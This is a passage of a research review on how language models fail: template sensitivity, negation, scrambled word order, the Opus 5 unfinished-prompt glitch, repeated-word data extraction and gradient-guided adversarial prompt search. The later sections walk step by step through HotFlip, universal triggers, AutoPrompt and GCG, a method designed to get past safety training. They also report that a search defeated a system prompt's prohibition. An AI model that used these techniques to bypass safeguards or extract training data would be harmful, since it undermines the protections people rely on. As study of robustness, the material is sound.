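Shaib and colleagues then tested models they hadn't trained, using tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instruction data with a fixed set of templates for each task. One task, Sentiment140, asks whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral. The researchers couldn't check which templates each model had seen with which tweets, so they used its answers as a guide. If the model labelled a tweet correctly with a template's exact wording, they counted that template as in-domain for the tweet, and otherwise as cross-domain. They then tried the other four versions of the template.

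| Version | OLMo-2-7B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.85 → 0.48 | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Antonym | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.14 | 0.67 → 0.22 |
| Disfluent | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.83 → 0.56 |
| Paraphrase | 0.59 → 0.24 | 0.88 → 0.67 | 0.75 → 0.57 | 0.50 → 0.67 |

The results table doesn't include the number of prompts behind these figures, but the decimals suggest very few. GPT-4o's scores fit 16 in-domain and 14 cross-domain prompts, so its drop from 0.69 to 0.36 could be 11 out of 16 against 5 out of 14. Llama-4-Maverick's scores fit 6 in-domain and 9 cross-domain prompts. Multiples of these numbers would also fit. If the smallest numbers are right, Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions in small samples, gives p ≈ 0.14 for GPT-4o's drop with synonyms. For GPT-4o-mini, 8 out of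 8 against 4 out of 9 gives p ≈ 0.03.

Llama's scores are the least informative. They were stable only with synonyms, at 0.33, which is what guessing among three labels would give, and they were much higher on nonsense prompts than on synonyms. On E-SNLI, an inference task, its score changed by no more than four points on any version. Shaib and colleagues interpret that as a sign that Llama had memorised answers rather than relied on templates.

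The sorting of the prompts is a more serious problem than the sample size. A model that fails on one wording will often fail on a close synonym too, whatever caused the first failure. A drop from "in-domain" to "cross-domain" would therefore appear in any model that is sensitive to wording, even if it had learned nothing about domains. The tests of prompt formats showed that many models are sensitive in this way.

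Shaib and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Of the four models, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have trained on these tasks, so they call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They also didn't test reasoning models. Zewe's claim in MIT News that "even the most powerful LLMs can make this mistake" goes further than the evidence. Nobody appears to have published a replication on 2026 models. In a separate case study, Shaib and colleagues found that borrowing a template from another domain could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

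### What is not the capital of Spain?

Some of the antonym prompts for Sentiment140 were negated questions. When asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" about a cheerful tweet, GPT-4o-mini replied that the attitude was positive, as if "not" were missing.

Newer models often make the same mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 pairs of questions that differ only in a negation, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" For each pair in which a model answered the original question correctly, they checked whether it changed its answer to the negated question or repeated the original one, such as "Madrid". Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer to 60.3% of the negated questions and GPT-5.6 Luna to 48.0%. Among the open models, the rate ranged from 28.9% for Llama 3.1 8B to 62.6% for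 Gemma 3 27B.

When the models did change their answers, the new answers were nearly always of the right type, such as another city. The models also repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. This counts somewhat against the idea that a model uses its knowledge of the right answer to decide what to exclude.

Some repetitions may be reasonable replies to an unnatural question. People rarely ask for a city that isn't the capital of Spain, so a chat model might treat "not" as a typo. The test measures whether models answer the question literally, which isn't always what a user wants.

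*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoided this ambiguity by using unfinished statements, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". It compared the scores that six open models gave to two possible next words, one correct with "not" and the other correct without it. The models gave the correct word the higher score for 92% to 97% of the positive statements but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Guessing would give 50%.

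The models hadn't simply ignored the negation, because adding it shifted the scores towards the correct word in more than 95% of the pairs for every model. Suppose "frog" scores 6 and "dog" scores 2 when the statement is about an amphibian. If adding "not" changes the scores to 4 and 3.5, the model still chooses "frog", but the gap has shrunk from 4 points to half a point.

Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with "amphibian" even when "not" comes before it. To test this, they restricted attention in those layers so that each position could draw only on itself and the first token of the prompt. Accuracy on negated statements rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral 7B. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best starting layer, chosen after trying every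 one. But they support the idea that an earlier part of the network handles the negation correctly and a later part partly undoes it.

The two papers describe differently how models process negation. According to Zhou and colleagues, the middle layers mainly combine "not gas" into a representation that favours "solid" and "liquid" and, to a lesser extent, lower the score of "gas". Yoon and colleagues found that negation reduces attention to "Spain", increases attention to "the capital of" and activates neurons that favour a stock alternative such as "Paris". Negation shifts the model's activations in a similar direction for many questions. When they subtracted that direction from the last position in the prompt, up to 48.6% of the answers went back to the original.

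They also disagree about why models fail. Zhou and colleagues blame the competing shortcut, whereas Yoon and colleagues argue that the suppression is too weak when the model is confident. Both could be true, since either would leave the original answer the most probable despite the "not". The stock alternative also causes errors. A model that tends to answer "Paris" to any negated question about capitals will be wrong when asked which city is not the capital of France.

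The effect of model size seems to have changed. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study of GPT-3 and similar models, which found that larger models could be even less sensitive to negation and that only instruction tuning reduced the problem. In the newer tests, the rate of changed answers rose from 39.1% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 62.6% for the 27-billion-parameter one. Accuracy in the 2026 benchmark also differed dramatically depending on whether the negation was a prefix, such as "un-", or the separate word "not", although the content was identical.

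### Words in the wrong order

Scrambling a sentence keeps its words but destroys its structure, the opposite of what a disfluent prompt does. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) scrambled the written reasoning from which models extract their final answers. On AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, models scored 62% to 90% when the reasoning's words were in random order, but at most 2.7% when random words replaced them. An OLMo model that had only been pretrained handled the scrambling about as well as the instruction-tuned version, so this tolerance doesn't come from later training.

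Finding an answer in a scrambled solution is easier than understanding a scrambled question, because the solution may contain the final number or the steps just before it. Still, the result shows that some tasks depend little on word order. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), models often explained scrambled fixed expressions correctly but failed to put the parts back in order.

Word order strongly affects a model's internal representations. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly different models represent the same sentences. Similarity was 0.47 when both models read the original sentences and 0.44 when one read paraphrases instead. It fell to 0.22 when one read scrambled versions, about the same as for a plain list of words. In the first layer, scrambled sentences resembled the originals more closely than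 paraphrases did, but in deeper layers the paraphrases were closer. Early layers therefore mostly reflect which words are present, while later layers depend more on how the words fit together.

Some sentences are hard for models because of their structure, even when the words are in the right order. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) found that the grade-school maths problems models got wrong had more complex syntax than the ones they got right. Restructuring the sentences corrected some of the wrong answers. But the researchers rephrased only the questions the models had already failed, so the score could not fall. If the answers varied from run to run, repeating the original questions would also have corrected some errors. A fairer test would rephrase every question and also count the answers that changed from right to wrong.

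### An invented verb in the passive

If models use grammatical patterns independently of meaning, they should be able to apply them to a meaningless word. Wilson and Frank tested this with the invented verb "blorked" in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026). Participants learned from active sentences which nouns could be the verb's subject and which could be its object. They then had to place the same nouns in passive sentences, such as "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___."

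The researchers varied how easily someone could guess a meaning for the made-up verb "blork". In one experiment, white things blorked red things, a pattern that fits no known English verb. In another, buildings blorked vehicles, which fits the less common verbs "house" and "shelter". In the easiest, people blorked drinks, which suggests "sip" or "gulp".

People could use the invented verb "blorked" in the passive even when it had no plausible meaning. In the experiment with white and red things, a statistical comparison favoured, by about 16 to 1, the conclusion that switching to the passive did not affect people's accuracy. All the language models did worse in the passive than in the active. Wilson and Frank report that the models succeeded only when "blorked" could take on a meaning like that of an existing verb.

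The models in this study were small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, and they learned the verb through fine-tuning, whereas people could draw on a lifetime of deliberate learning. Larger models might do better. But the result is consistent with OLMo-2's low scores on disfluent prompts. In both cases, the right grammatical pattern was not enough for the models to do well without meaningful words.

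### Checking which words drive a prediction

A correct answer doesn't show whether a model used the relevant words or a shortcut. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) look for evidence in the probabilities of individual tokens. They use minimal pairs, pairs of texts that differ in only one or a few key words.

Their measure is perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicted a text. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

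perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

For a single token with probability p, perplexity equals 1/p, so a token with a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

One task tests whether models recognize ambiguity. "Andrei approached the person with a green chair" can mean that either of them had the chair, while "the person who had a green chair" has only one reading. The correct prompt labels the first sentence ambiguous and the second unambiguous, and the incorrect prompt swaps the labels. A model gets the item right if the correct prompt has the lower perplexity. To check whether it did so for the expected reason, Prins and colleagues match up the tokens in the two prompts and calculate what share of the total perplexity difference comes from the words that create or remove the ambiguity. If the differences add up to 12 and those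 words contribute 6, their share is 0.5.

Longer sentences have more tokens that can add to the total, so the researchers also use a normalised version. They subtract the median share of all tokens from the average share of a key token, and record whether the effect favours the correct prompt.

They tested four base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. To check the method, they first used lists of nonsense words in which one real word made the difference, and that word accounted for most of the change, as expected. In the ambiguity task, the key words had the strongest influence and sometimes explained the whole difference. The key words explained at most half of the difference in tests of stereotypes, of whether a noun referred to something living, and of agreement between words such as "herself" and the noun they refer to. A model's accuracy on a task didn't predict how much of the difference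 the key words explained.

Prins and colleagues conclude that the models also rely on unexpected cues. In the stereotype task, full stops accounted for part of the difference in all four models. Some of this effect on other words is legitimate. Replacing "with" by "who had" changes what is likely to come next, so even a model that handled the sentence perfectly would assign different probabilities to later words. The probability of a full stop also depends on whether the sentence seems complete. If the key words account for a low share of the difference, the effect reached beyond them, but this doesn't establish that the model used a shortcut. Testing for one would require changing the suspected cue and checking whether the model's preference changes with it.

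## Why do unfinished phrases and repeated words make chat models write strange text?

Prompts made only of common tokens can still produce very odd replies. In July 2026, users found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes responded to an unfinished message with an essay, a short story or what looked like somebody else's conversation. An older problem appears when a model has to repeat one word for a long time. Glitch tokens cause errors because the model never properly learned them, but in these cases the model has learned every token well and their arrangement causes the trouble.

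### The Opus 5 case

The first reports appeared on X on 27 July. One user posted a text that reliably confused Opus 5. Another blamed a dividing line of spaced dashes, which he thought made the model treat the user's turn as unfinished. His screenshots showed replies that began with a bare colon. Austin's Nerdy Things published its test of three unspaced dashes the next day. *What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) reports that a post by Matt Henderson on 29 July brought the prompt "see the below —" to a larger audience, and that discussion spread to Reddit and the forum LessWrong.

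When Nicholls first tried that prompt, Claude replied that nothing had arrived. When Nicholls tried the same words again, Claude wrote a short biography of Nicholls's late father, an editor of science fiction reference books. Later replies included a request to make a story about a duck "more mature and dark" and a journal's rejection letter for a study Nicholls had never done.

Other people had trouble reproducing the effect. In the comments on *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, one user saw strange replies about 70% of the time, but only after another user corrected the form of the dash. A third tried more than 30 times on the claude.ai website without success, but the prompt worked through the API, the interface that programmers use to send requests. Someone who compared accounts on the same subscription tier concluded that some never showed the behaviour.

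Users also reported the effect in the older Opus 4.8 and in Claude Fable. From 2 August, Nicholls could no longer trigger it reliably in Opus 5, although it still worked in Opus 4.8. Anthropic may have fixed something, but it had not commented publicly when Nicholls wrote. Nobody appears to have published a test on later Claude models.

### 649 messages of punctuation

All of this evidence comes from informal tests by users. The largest, on Austin's Nerdy Things, used 649 requests through Amazon's Bedrock service and another 720 sent directly to Anthropic's API. Opus 5, the model under study, ran the tests and drafted the analysis of its own responses. A rival model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed the findings and rejected two. Austin's Nerdy Things published the raw responses, so others can check the counts.

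One early test used 72 requests to compare short messages, with no other instructions to the model.

| Message | Average length of reply (tokens) |
|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 |
| Ten dashes | 1,399 |
| `---` | 1,326 |
| `___` | 666 |
| `===` | 464 |
| `***` | 254 |
| `<hr>`, `...`, `1.`, `>` and similar | 84 to 223 |
| `--` | 96 |
| `-` | 91 |
| hi | 34 |

The blog's conclusion that the trigger is the grammar of Markdown doesn't fit the table very well. Markdown is a notation in which "##" starts a heading and three dashes draw a horizontal line. A lone "-", "1." or ">" is also valid Markdown, for an empty list item or quotation, but none of them had the effect. "===" has no special meaning on its own, yet it got fairly long replies. Replies to the same message also varied enormously, so with only about five requests for each, the averages are very rough. The strongest triggers often appear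 at the top of a document, which may matter more than whether they are valid Markdown.

The tests on Anthropic's API give a clearer result. They all used the message "---" but varied the system prompt (instructions that a service places before the conversation) and whether the model could reason before answering.

| System prompt | Reasoning | Replies that were documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 7 to 10 of 12 |
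| None | On | 10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | Off | 9 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | On | 1 of 12 |
| One line saying that Claude is chatting with a user | Both settings | 0 of 24 |

Claude asked for clarification every time it was given the last prompt. The dashes were the same in every row, so they can't be faulty vocabulary entries like " SolidGoldMagikarp". A repair like GlitchPatch, which swaps bad tokens for good ones, would have nothing to replace.

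The table may also explain some of the failed replications, because claude.ai supplies a system prompt, unlike a bare API request. But the blog tested punctuation, a day before "see the below —" became widely known, and some users got strange replies to that phrase on claude.ai. So a system prompt that stops the effect with three dashes may not stop it with other messages.

Small changes also had a large effect on refusals. The API refused to return a reply in all 12 attempts when the message was the unfinished title "# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of". It never refused in 12 attempts when the number was removed or when "Blacksmith" replaced "Cartographer". Nothing in the title is harmful, and the blog's author has no explanation.

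### Were other users' prompts leaking?

Some users thought Claude was showing them other people's private messages. Two events gave them some reason to worry, although no evidence connects either one to the unfinished prompts. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 July that Claude conversations had appeared in Google's search results, but only ones that users had chosen to share by link. cside's *AI API security* (2026) describes an incident in June in which some API users said they had received answers to other people's requests. Anthropic recorded "elevated errors" that day and had not confirmed that any data crossed between customers.

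Claude's strange text is unlikely to have leaked from other users' conversations. Nicholls had Claude's memory feature on, and many replies mixed up names and projects from those saved memories, which couldn't have come from a stranger's conversation. The supposed users also wrote like Claude, often using "load-bearing" and "genuinely". In the punctuation tests, "cartograph" appeared in the first line of 14 of 160 early replies, and the title "The Cartographer's Confession" appeared repeatedly above different stories. Real users are unlikely to write about mapmakers that often. People could even choose the subject of the text. According to *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, "see the math proof below" produced a proof, though not a good one.

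In an earlier case, a blogger at noperator.dev asked Claude's research feature about the causes of the First World War and found text about Hebrew calligraphy lessons in a heading. The text looked like another person's request, but Anthropic replied that the feature was displaying its internal instructions by mistake, including example questions the company had written.

Nicholls can't disprove a leak but considers it "vanishingly unlikely". That seems right, because a model trained on many user messages can generate new ones.

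### Continuing the user's message

The other explanation is that Opus 5 treated the user's turn as unfinished and continued it, as a base model would. Austin's Nerdy Things tested this by sending the start of a settings block like those at the top of many web documents. The message ended with "layout: post". Some replies began with "_id:", "_title:" or "_categories:", which join onto the user's last word to make "post_id", "post_title" and "post_categories". Text from a stranger's message would be unlikely to fit this way.

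This could happen because the service left out the marker that closes the user's turn, or because the model received the marker and gave it too little weight. A missing marker would produce exactly this kind of continuation, so the blog's result doesn't rule out the chat template as the cause, though the blog treats it as proof that the template wasn't at fault.

Another test makes a missing closing marker a less likely explanation. When the message was "The quick brown fo", Opus 5 replied in all 12 attempts that the message seemed cut off. If the marker had been missing from every message, the model should often have continued this one too. It did continue the text when the broken word was part of a settings block ("title: The Carto"). The model therefore seems to weigh the marker against other signs of whether the text is complete, and a document that has barely started is a strong sign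 that more text should follow. This would also explain why a system prompt that mentions a user and a conversation stops the effect.

A commenter on Young's LessWrong page about an earlier Claude failure similarly argues that, without the markers, a model would receive one undivided text and might continue the user's side because it came last. In the retokenization experiments, a small Llama model trained without a template also failed to learn that a reply is a separate turn.

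Models also sometimes mistook their own text for a user's. In one of the punctuation tests, Opus 5 wrote a message from an imaginary user about making mooncakes for a grandmother. The message broke off at "Am I". The model then reasoned about what this user had probably meant to ask and gave advice on the dough. Similarly, when users asked Claude to explain a strange reply, it told them that they had written the text themselves. Models' accounts of their own behaviour are often unreliable, but this one is consistent with a mix-up between speakers.

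Some replies don't fit the explanation so well. One began "'d like you to write", as if continuing the word "I" rather than a message made of punctuation. Claude's replies also differ from those of a real base model, which wouldn't have Claude's habits of style and probably wouldn't return so often to the same themes. Several users noticed a lot of text about delusions and mental health crises, and one suggested that it came from the model's safety training. But these themes may also have seemed common because that user had mostly typed "see the transcript below", which invites conversations, and because people are more likely to post disturbing replies than dull ones. Users also disagree about whether the effect weakens Claude's safety training.

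### Repeating one word

In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that when ChatGPT was told to repeat a single word forever, even one as ordinary as "poem", it eventually stopped and began writing unrelated text. Some of that text came from its training data, which made the finding a privacy concern.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona et al., 2025) proposes an explanation for the effect of repeated words. Many models direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink, and models depend on it to write fluently. The network has to recognise which token comes first to create one.

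Repetition makes that difficult. At each position, an attention layer computes a weighted average of values from that position and the ones before it:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = 1

In many models, token order affects the first layer's attention weights a but not the values v that the layer averages. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output is v₁. If every token is the same, all the values are equal, so the average is v₁ at every position. The next part of the network therefore receives the same input for the hundredth copy as for the first token, and turns both into attention sinks.

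A real prompt also contains an instruction, which changes the average slightly. Suppose the instruction has ten tokens and the layer weighs every position equally. Ten copies of the word then make up half of the average, and 1,000 copies make up 99%. This is why a very long run of copies can do harm even though a few repetitions do not.

Yona and colleagues also found sequences without repetition that disrupt the same mechanism, and designed a small change to the network that fixed the problem without hurting general performance. Their account better explains how the mechanism fails than what the model writes next. Applying it to ChatGPT is also an inference, because outsiders can't inspect that model's weights.

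Newer models may resist this kind of prompt better. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a test of gpt-oss-20b with the Garak scanner, which runs many standard attacks on a model. The model passed 254 of 256 repeated-token probes. The probes look for leaked data, so a model could pass without repeating the word correctly. One model's result also gives little indication of how others would do.

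### When a model can't stop repeating itself

The opposite failure is a repetition loop, where a model repeats itself without being asked. One Opus 5 run in the punctuation tests began with what should have been hidden reasoning. Within about 1,500 characters, the model drafted a sensible two-sentence reply that asked for clarification. It then wrote "Done." 27 times, "Final." 23 times and "Answer." 22 times, along with other short lines. About 3,800 characters after drafting the reply, it wrote that it was stuck in a loop and gave the answer. Nicholls had to stop another reply by hand after it repeated "Please break the loop" several dozen times.

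A model can get stuck repeating a phrase because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. In 2019 Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed with GPT-2 that a phrase becomes more probable each time it repeats. A loop with a 90% chance of repeating again continues for nine more rounds on average, while one with a 99% chance continues for 99. Sampling can end the loop in any round, but greedy decoding continues it as long as the repeated phrase remains the most probable choice.

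Models can get stuck repeating ordinary words. Opus 5 got stuck on "Done." and "Final.", which are very common tokens, so the endless repetition a user reported in GPT-6 doesn't have to involve a glitch token either.

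## How does a search guided by gradients find the tokens that produce a chosen output?

Anyone who has a model's weights can search for strange prompts like the Opus 5 ones, which users found by accident. They choose a text, such as "Good morning, everyone.", and run a program that searches for a string of tokens that makes the model write it. The string usually looks like nonsense because the program selects it only for its effect on the output.

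### Why a program can't try every string

The chosen text is called the target completion. If its tokens are y₁ to yₘ and the program can choose n prompt tokens, written together as x, it looks for the x with the lowest loss:

loss(x) = −log P(y₁, y₂, …, yₘ | x)

If the greeting has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn, the whole greeting has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of 1.02. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to write it. If the loss is below about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the greeting has a probability above one half. Each token's probability must then also be above one half, so greedy decoding will produce the greeting exactly.

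A vocabulary of V tokens gives Vⁿ possible strings of n tokens. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a program could test every one-token string in a reasonable time. But there are 2.5 billion two-token strings and about 10⁴⁷ ten-token strings. Testing all the ten-token strings at a billion per second would take more than 10³⁰ years. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", but used a gradient-guided search for answers of two or three tokens.

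Developers train models with gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A program can compute the same kind of gradient for a token's embedding. But a slightly changed embedding doesn't correspond to any token, so nobody could type it. The program has to replace one token with another, which usually changes the embedding much more.

### How HotFlip estimates the effect of a swap

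HotFlip uses the gradient to predict what a complete swap would do. Let e be the embedding of the current token, e′ the embedding of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the loss at e. Each number in g gives the slope of the loss in one direction. If the slopes stayed the same all the way from e to e′, the change in the loss would be the distance moved in each direction multiplied by the slope in that direction, added together:

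change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · g

This is called a first-order estimate. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) writes it using one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the position of the chosen token and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding, so the gradient for vocabulary entry b is e_b · g. Swapping token a for token b removes the 1 at a and adds a 1 at b, so the estimated change is e_b · g − e_a · g, which is the same formula.

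The model runs forward once to calculate the loss and backward once to calculate the gradient. The program can then use simple multiplication to estimate how every token swap at every position would change the loss.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the gradient is (0.5, −1), the old embedding is (1, 0), and there are three possible replacements. The last column gives the change the program would measure if it ran the model on each replacement.

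| Replacement | Difference from old embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 | −0.3 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 + 0 = +0.5 | +0.4 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.8 |

The first replacement has the best estimate, but the third lowers the loss more. The estimate is wrong because the slopes change between embeddings. The estimates still correctly rule out the second replacement. Later methods therefore use them to shortlist replacements, then run the model on the shortlisted strings before accepting one.

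Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted to fool a classifier that read news articles letter by letter and sorted them into four topics, so they looked for swaps that raised the loss of the correct answer. In one article, changing the last letter of "mood" moved the classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% confidence in "Sci/Tech". A search for a target completion looks instead for swaps that lower the loss of that completion.

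Beam search combines several changes by keeping a fixed number of partly edited articles and extending each of them at every step. The search could change at most 10% of the characters. It made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the articles. Human readers' median accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.5% to 85.7%.

Swapping whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech, so that the sentence would probably keep its meaning. Under these rules, they could create adversarial examples from only 2% of the film reviews that a second classifier had labelled correctly.

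### Universal triggers

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) adds a short string, called a trigger, in front of the unchanged original text. To find one trigger that works on many texts, the method averages the loss and the gradient over a batch of examples. It starts from a string such as "the the the" and replaces its tokens one position at a time.

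The program also ran the most promising candidates through the model, which HotFlip's beam search did not do. For reading comprehension, it kept five versions of the trigger and tried 20 replacements for each, so it tested up to 100 triggers per position on a whole batch of texts. Keeping several versions improved the results considerably in that task but made little difference in classification.

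Adding one word to positive film reviews reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 46%. Three words reduced it to 29.1%, and ten to 13%. In the reading test, the target answer to every question beginning with "where" was "New York". Placing only those two words before a passage made the model give that answer 16.9% of the time. When the search also chose words to place around them, the rate rose to 42.9%.

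Wallace and colleagues considered it impossible to make a good language model write one exact sentence after any user's text, because the model would continue whatever the user had written. So for GPT-2, they aimed for a type of content rather than particular words.

### AutoPrompt

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used nearly the same search in *AutoPrompt* to help models perform a task. They worked with BERT and RoBERTa, which predict a missing word in the middle of a text. AutoPrompt adds a few tokens and a blank to a film review, then adjusts the tokens until the words the model predicts for the blank separate positive reviews from negative ones. A second procedure chooses which predicted words count as positive or negative.

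At each step, the program considers one token position and uses the gradient to select the k most promising replacements. It then runs the model once with each. It uses one batch of reviews to select these candidates, another to choose among them, and a third set to select the final prompt. This makes it less likely that a prompt is chosen because it happens to suit a few reviews.

| Model | Prompt written by a person (%) | AutoPrompt (%) | Fine-tuned model (%) |
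|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 82.3 | 93.5 |
| RoBERTa | 85.2 | 91.4 | 96.7 |

AutoPrompt also retrieved more facts from BERT than the best earlier single prompts, raising the share of correct first answers from 34.1% to 43.3%. Shin and colleagues interpret such gains as evidence that the models already had the knowledge. That is plausible because the weights never change, but the program fitted the prompts to labelled examples, which could have supplied some of the information. Trying different settings for the sentiment task took two days on eight graphics processors, and the resulting prompts made no sense to a reader.

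### Moving between tokens and then choosing the nearest

Other methods let the embeddings take any values during the search and convert them to real tokens later. This allows ordinary gradient descent, but the conversion, called projection, can undo the progress.

In the two-dimensional example, gradient descent moves from (1, 0) against the gradient. A step of size 0.4 leads to (0.8, 0.4). The nearest token embedding is still (1, 0), so projection restores the old token. A step of size 0.6 leads to (0.7, 0.6), which is nearest to (1, 1), the best of the three replacements. A step of size 1.4 leads to (0.3, 1.4), which is nearest to (0, 1), a worse replacement. The result therefore depends on the step size and on where the token embeddings lie.

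Wallace and colleagues tried taking small steps and projecting to the nearest token, but they found triggers faster with HotFlip's estimate. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) found on a related problem that projection works better when the program checks the real tokens often. They used a program to try to recover ten tokens from the activations those tokens had produced in GPT-2's last layer. For each position, the program adjusted a continuous embedding until the activations matched, and only then tested nearby tokens, starting with the closest.

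| Setting | Maximum steps per token | Maximum tokens tested | Prompts recovered exactly (%) | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | 35.0 | 9.7 |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9 | 15.4 |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5 | 27.5 |

Słowikowski and Majewski emphasise the benefit of testing more tokens, but the high-accuracy setting also doubled the number of steps. With 2,000 steps and at most 2,000 tokens tested, the program recovered about 84% of the prompts, so both changes probably helped. Ten thousand tokens is about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the search could rely heavily on trial and error. Most failures involved common function words with a leading space, whose embeddings lie close to those of many other tokens.

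An earlier method, SIPIT, projects to a real token at every step and stops when one reproduces the activations. On the same 100 prompts, it recovered every prompt and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 17.8 for the baseline setting. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the difference in accuracy to how often each method checks real tokens.

Recovering a prompt from its activations is easier than finding a prompt that produces a greeting, because the activations allow a program to solve one position at a time and confirm each answer. When the goal is a target completion, the loss depends on all the prompt tokens together, so the program can't tell whether the first token is right until it has chosen the others.

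### Greedy coordinate gradient

In 2023 a method called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) made searches for exact completions much more successful. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, describe it as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. Given a starting string and a target such as the greeting, the program repeats four steps:

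1. It runs the model forwards and backwards to get the gradient at every position in the string.
2. At each position, it shortlists the k tokens with the best estimates.
3. It makes B copies of the string and changes one token in each, choosing a random position and a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs the model on all B copies and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

Suppose the string has 20 tokens and k is 256. The shortlists then contain 5,120 possible swaps, and the program might test 512 of them at each step. Testing every possible swap with GPT-2's vocabulary would take about a million forward passes per step. Even with the shortlists, testing candidates over 500 steps takes 256,000 forward passes. Zou and colleagues say these tests account for by far the largest part of the computation.

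AutoPrompt chooses one position before it tests any replacements, whereas GCG tests swaps at many positions and keeps the best. Zou and colleagues found that this made a surprisingly large difference, even when both methods tested the same number of candidates. GCG got the open chat model Vicuna to produce 88 of 100 target strings exactly, while AutoPrompt got it to produce 25. PEZ and GBDA, two methods that use continuous relaxation, did not get it to produce any.

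A likely reason is that only a few positions offer a useful swap at any moment. If two of the 20 positions offer one, a program that picks a position at random will miss them in nine steps out of ten. GCG would run about 51 of its 512 tests on those two positions in every step.

GCG can also search for one string that works with many prompts by adding up the prompts' losses. It starts with a single prompt and adds another once the string works on all the current ones. Zou and colleagues designed GCG to get around models' safety training, and it worked on several models.

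### How short can the prompt be?

In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GCG to test whether models had memorised famous quotations. They reasoned that if a short prompt can produce a longer text exactly, the model must have stored some of that text in its weights. They divide the length of the text by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it, and count any ratio above 1 as memorisation. For example, if the shortest prompt that produces a 30-token quotation is six tokens long, the ratio is 5.

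To find a short prompt that makes a model write a chosen quotation, one program starts with five random tokens and runs greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) for up to 200 steps. If the model writes the quotation, the program starts again with one token fewer. If not, it adds five tokens and allows 20% more steps, because longer strings usually need more. In one case, Llama-2-7B-chat wrote the quotation after the request "Give me a famous quote." and two extra tokens. When a system prompt told the model not to give famous quotations, a new search still found tokens that produced it.

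The method uses the shortest prompt that the search found, but a better search might find a shorter one, so the true ratio could be higher. A high ratio also doesn't always mean that the model memorised the text. For example, the researchers point out that "count from 1 to 1000" is a short prompt with a very long answer.

A search can also find prompts that make the rest of a sentence more likely than its real beginning does. In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025) used GCG to replace the beginnings of sentences from ordinary prose with nonsense strings. In all four examples they print, the small model SmolLM-360M gave the rest of the sentence a lower loss after the nonsense string than after the original beginning. For the words "British Army was divided", the loss fell from 11.2 to 7.2.

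Lower loss does not mean that the model would reliably write those words. The lowest of the four new losses was 4.6. If that is the total for the whole continuation, the model has only about a 1% chance of writing it, and if it is an average per token, the chance is even lower. Gabrielli and colleagues also say that small changes to these prompts usually destroy the effect.

### How reliable is the gradient estimate?

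Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how well the estimate predicts good swaps in *ADAPT*. They were looking for short prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, meaning a pattern of activity that responds to something specific, such as text about Marvel films. GCG can use the same steps for this goal as for producing a target completion.

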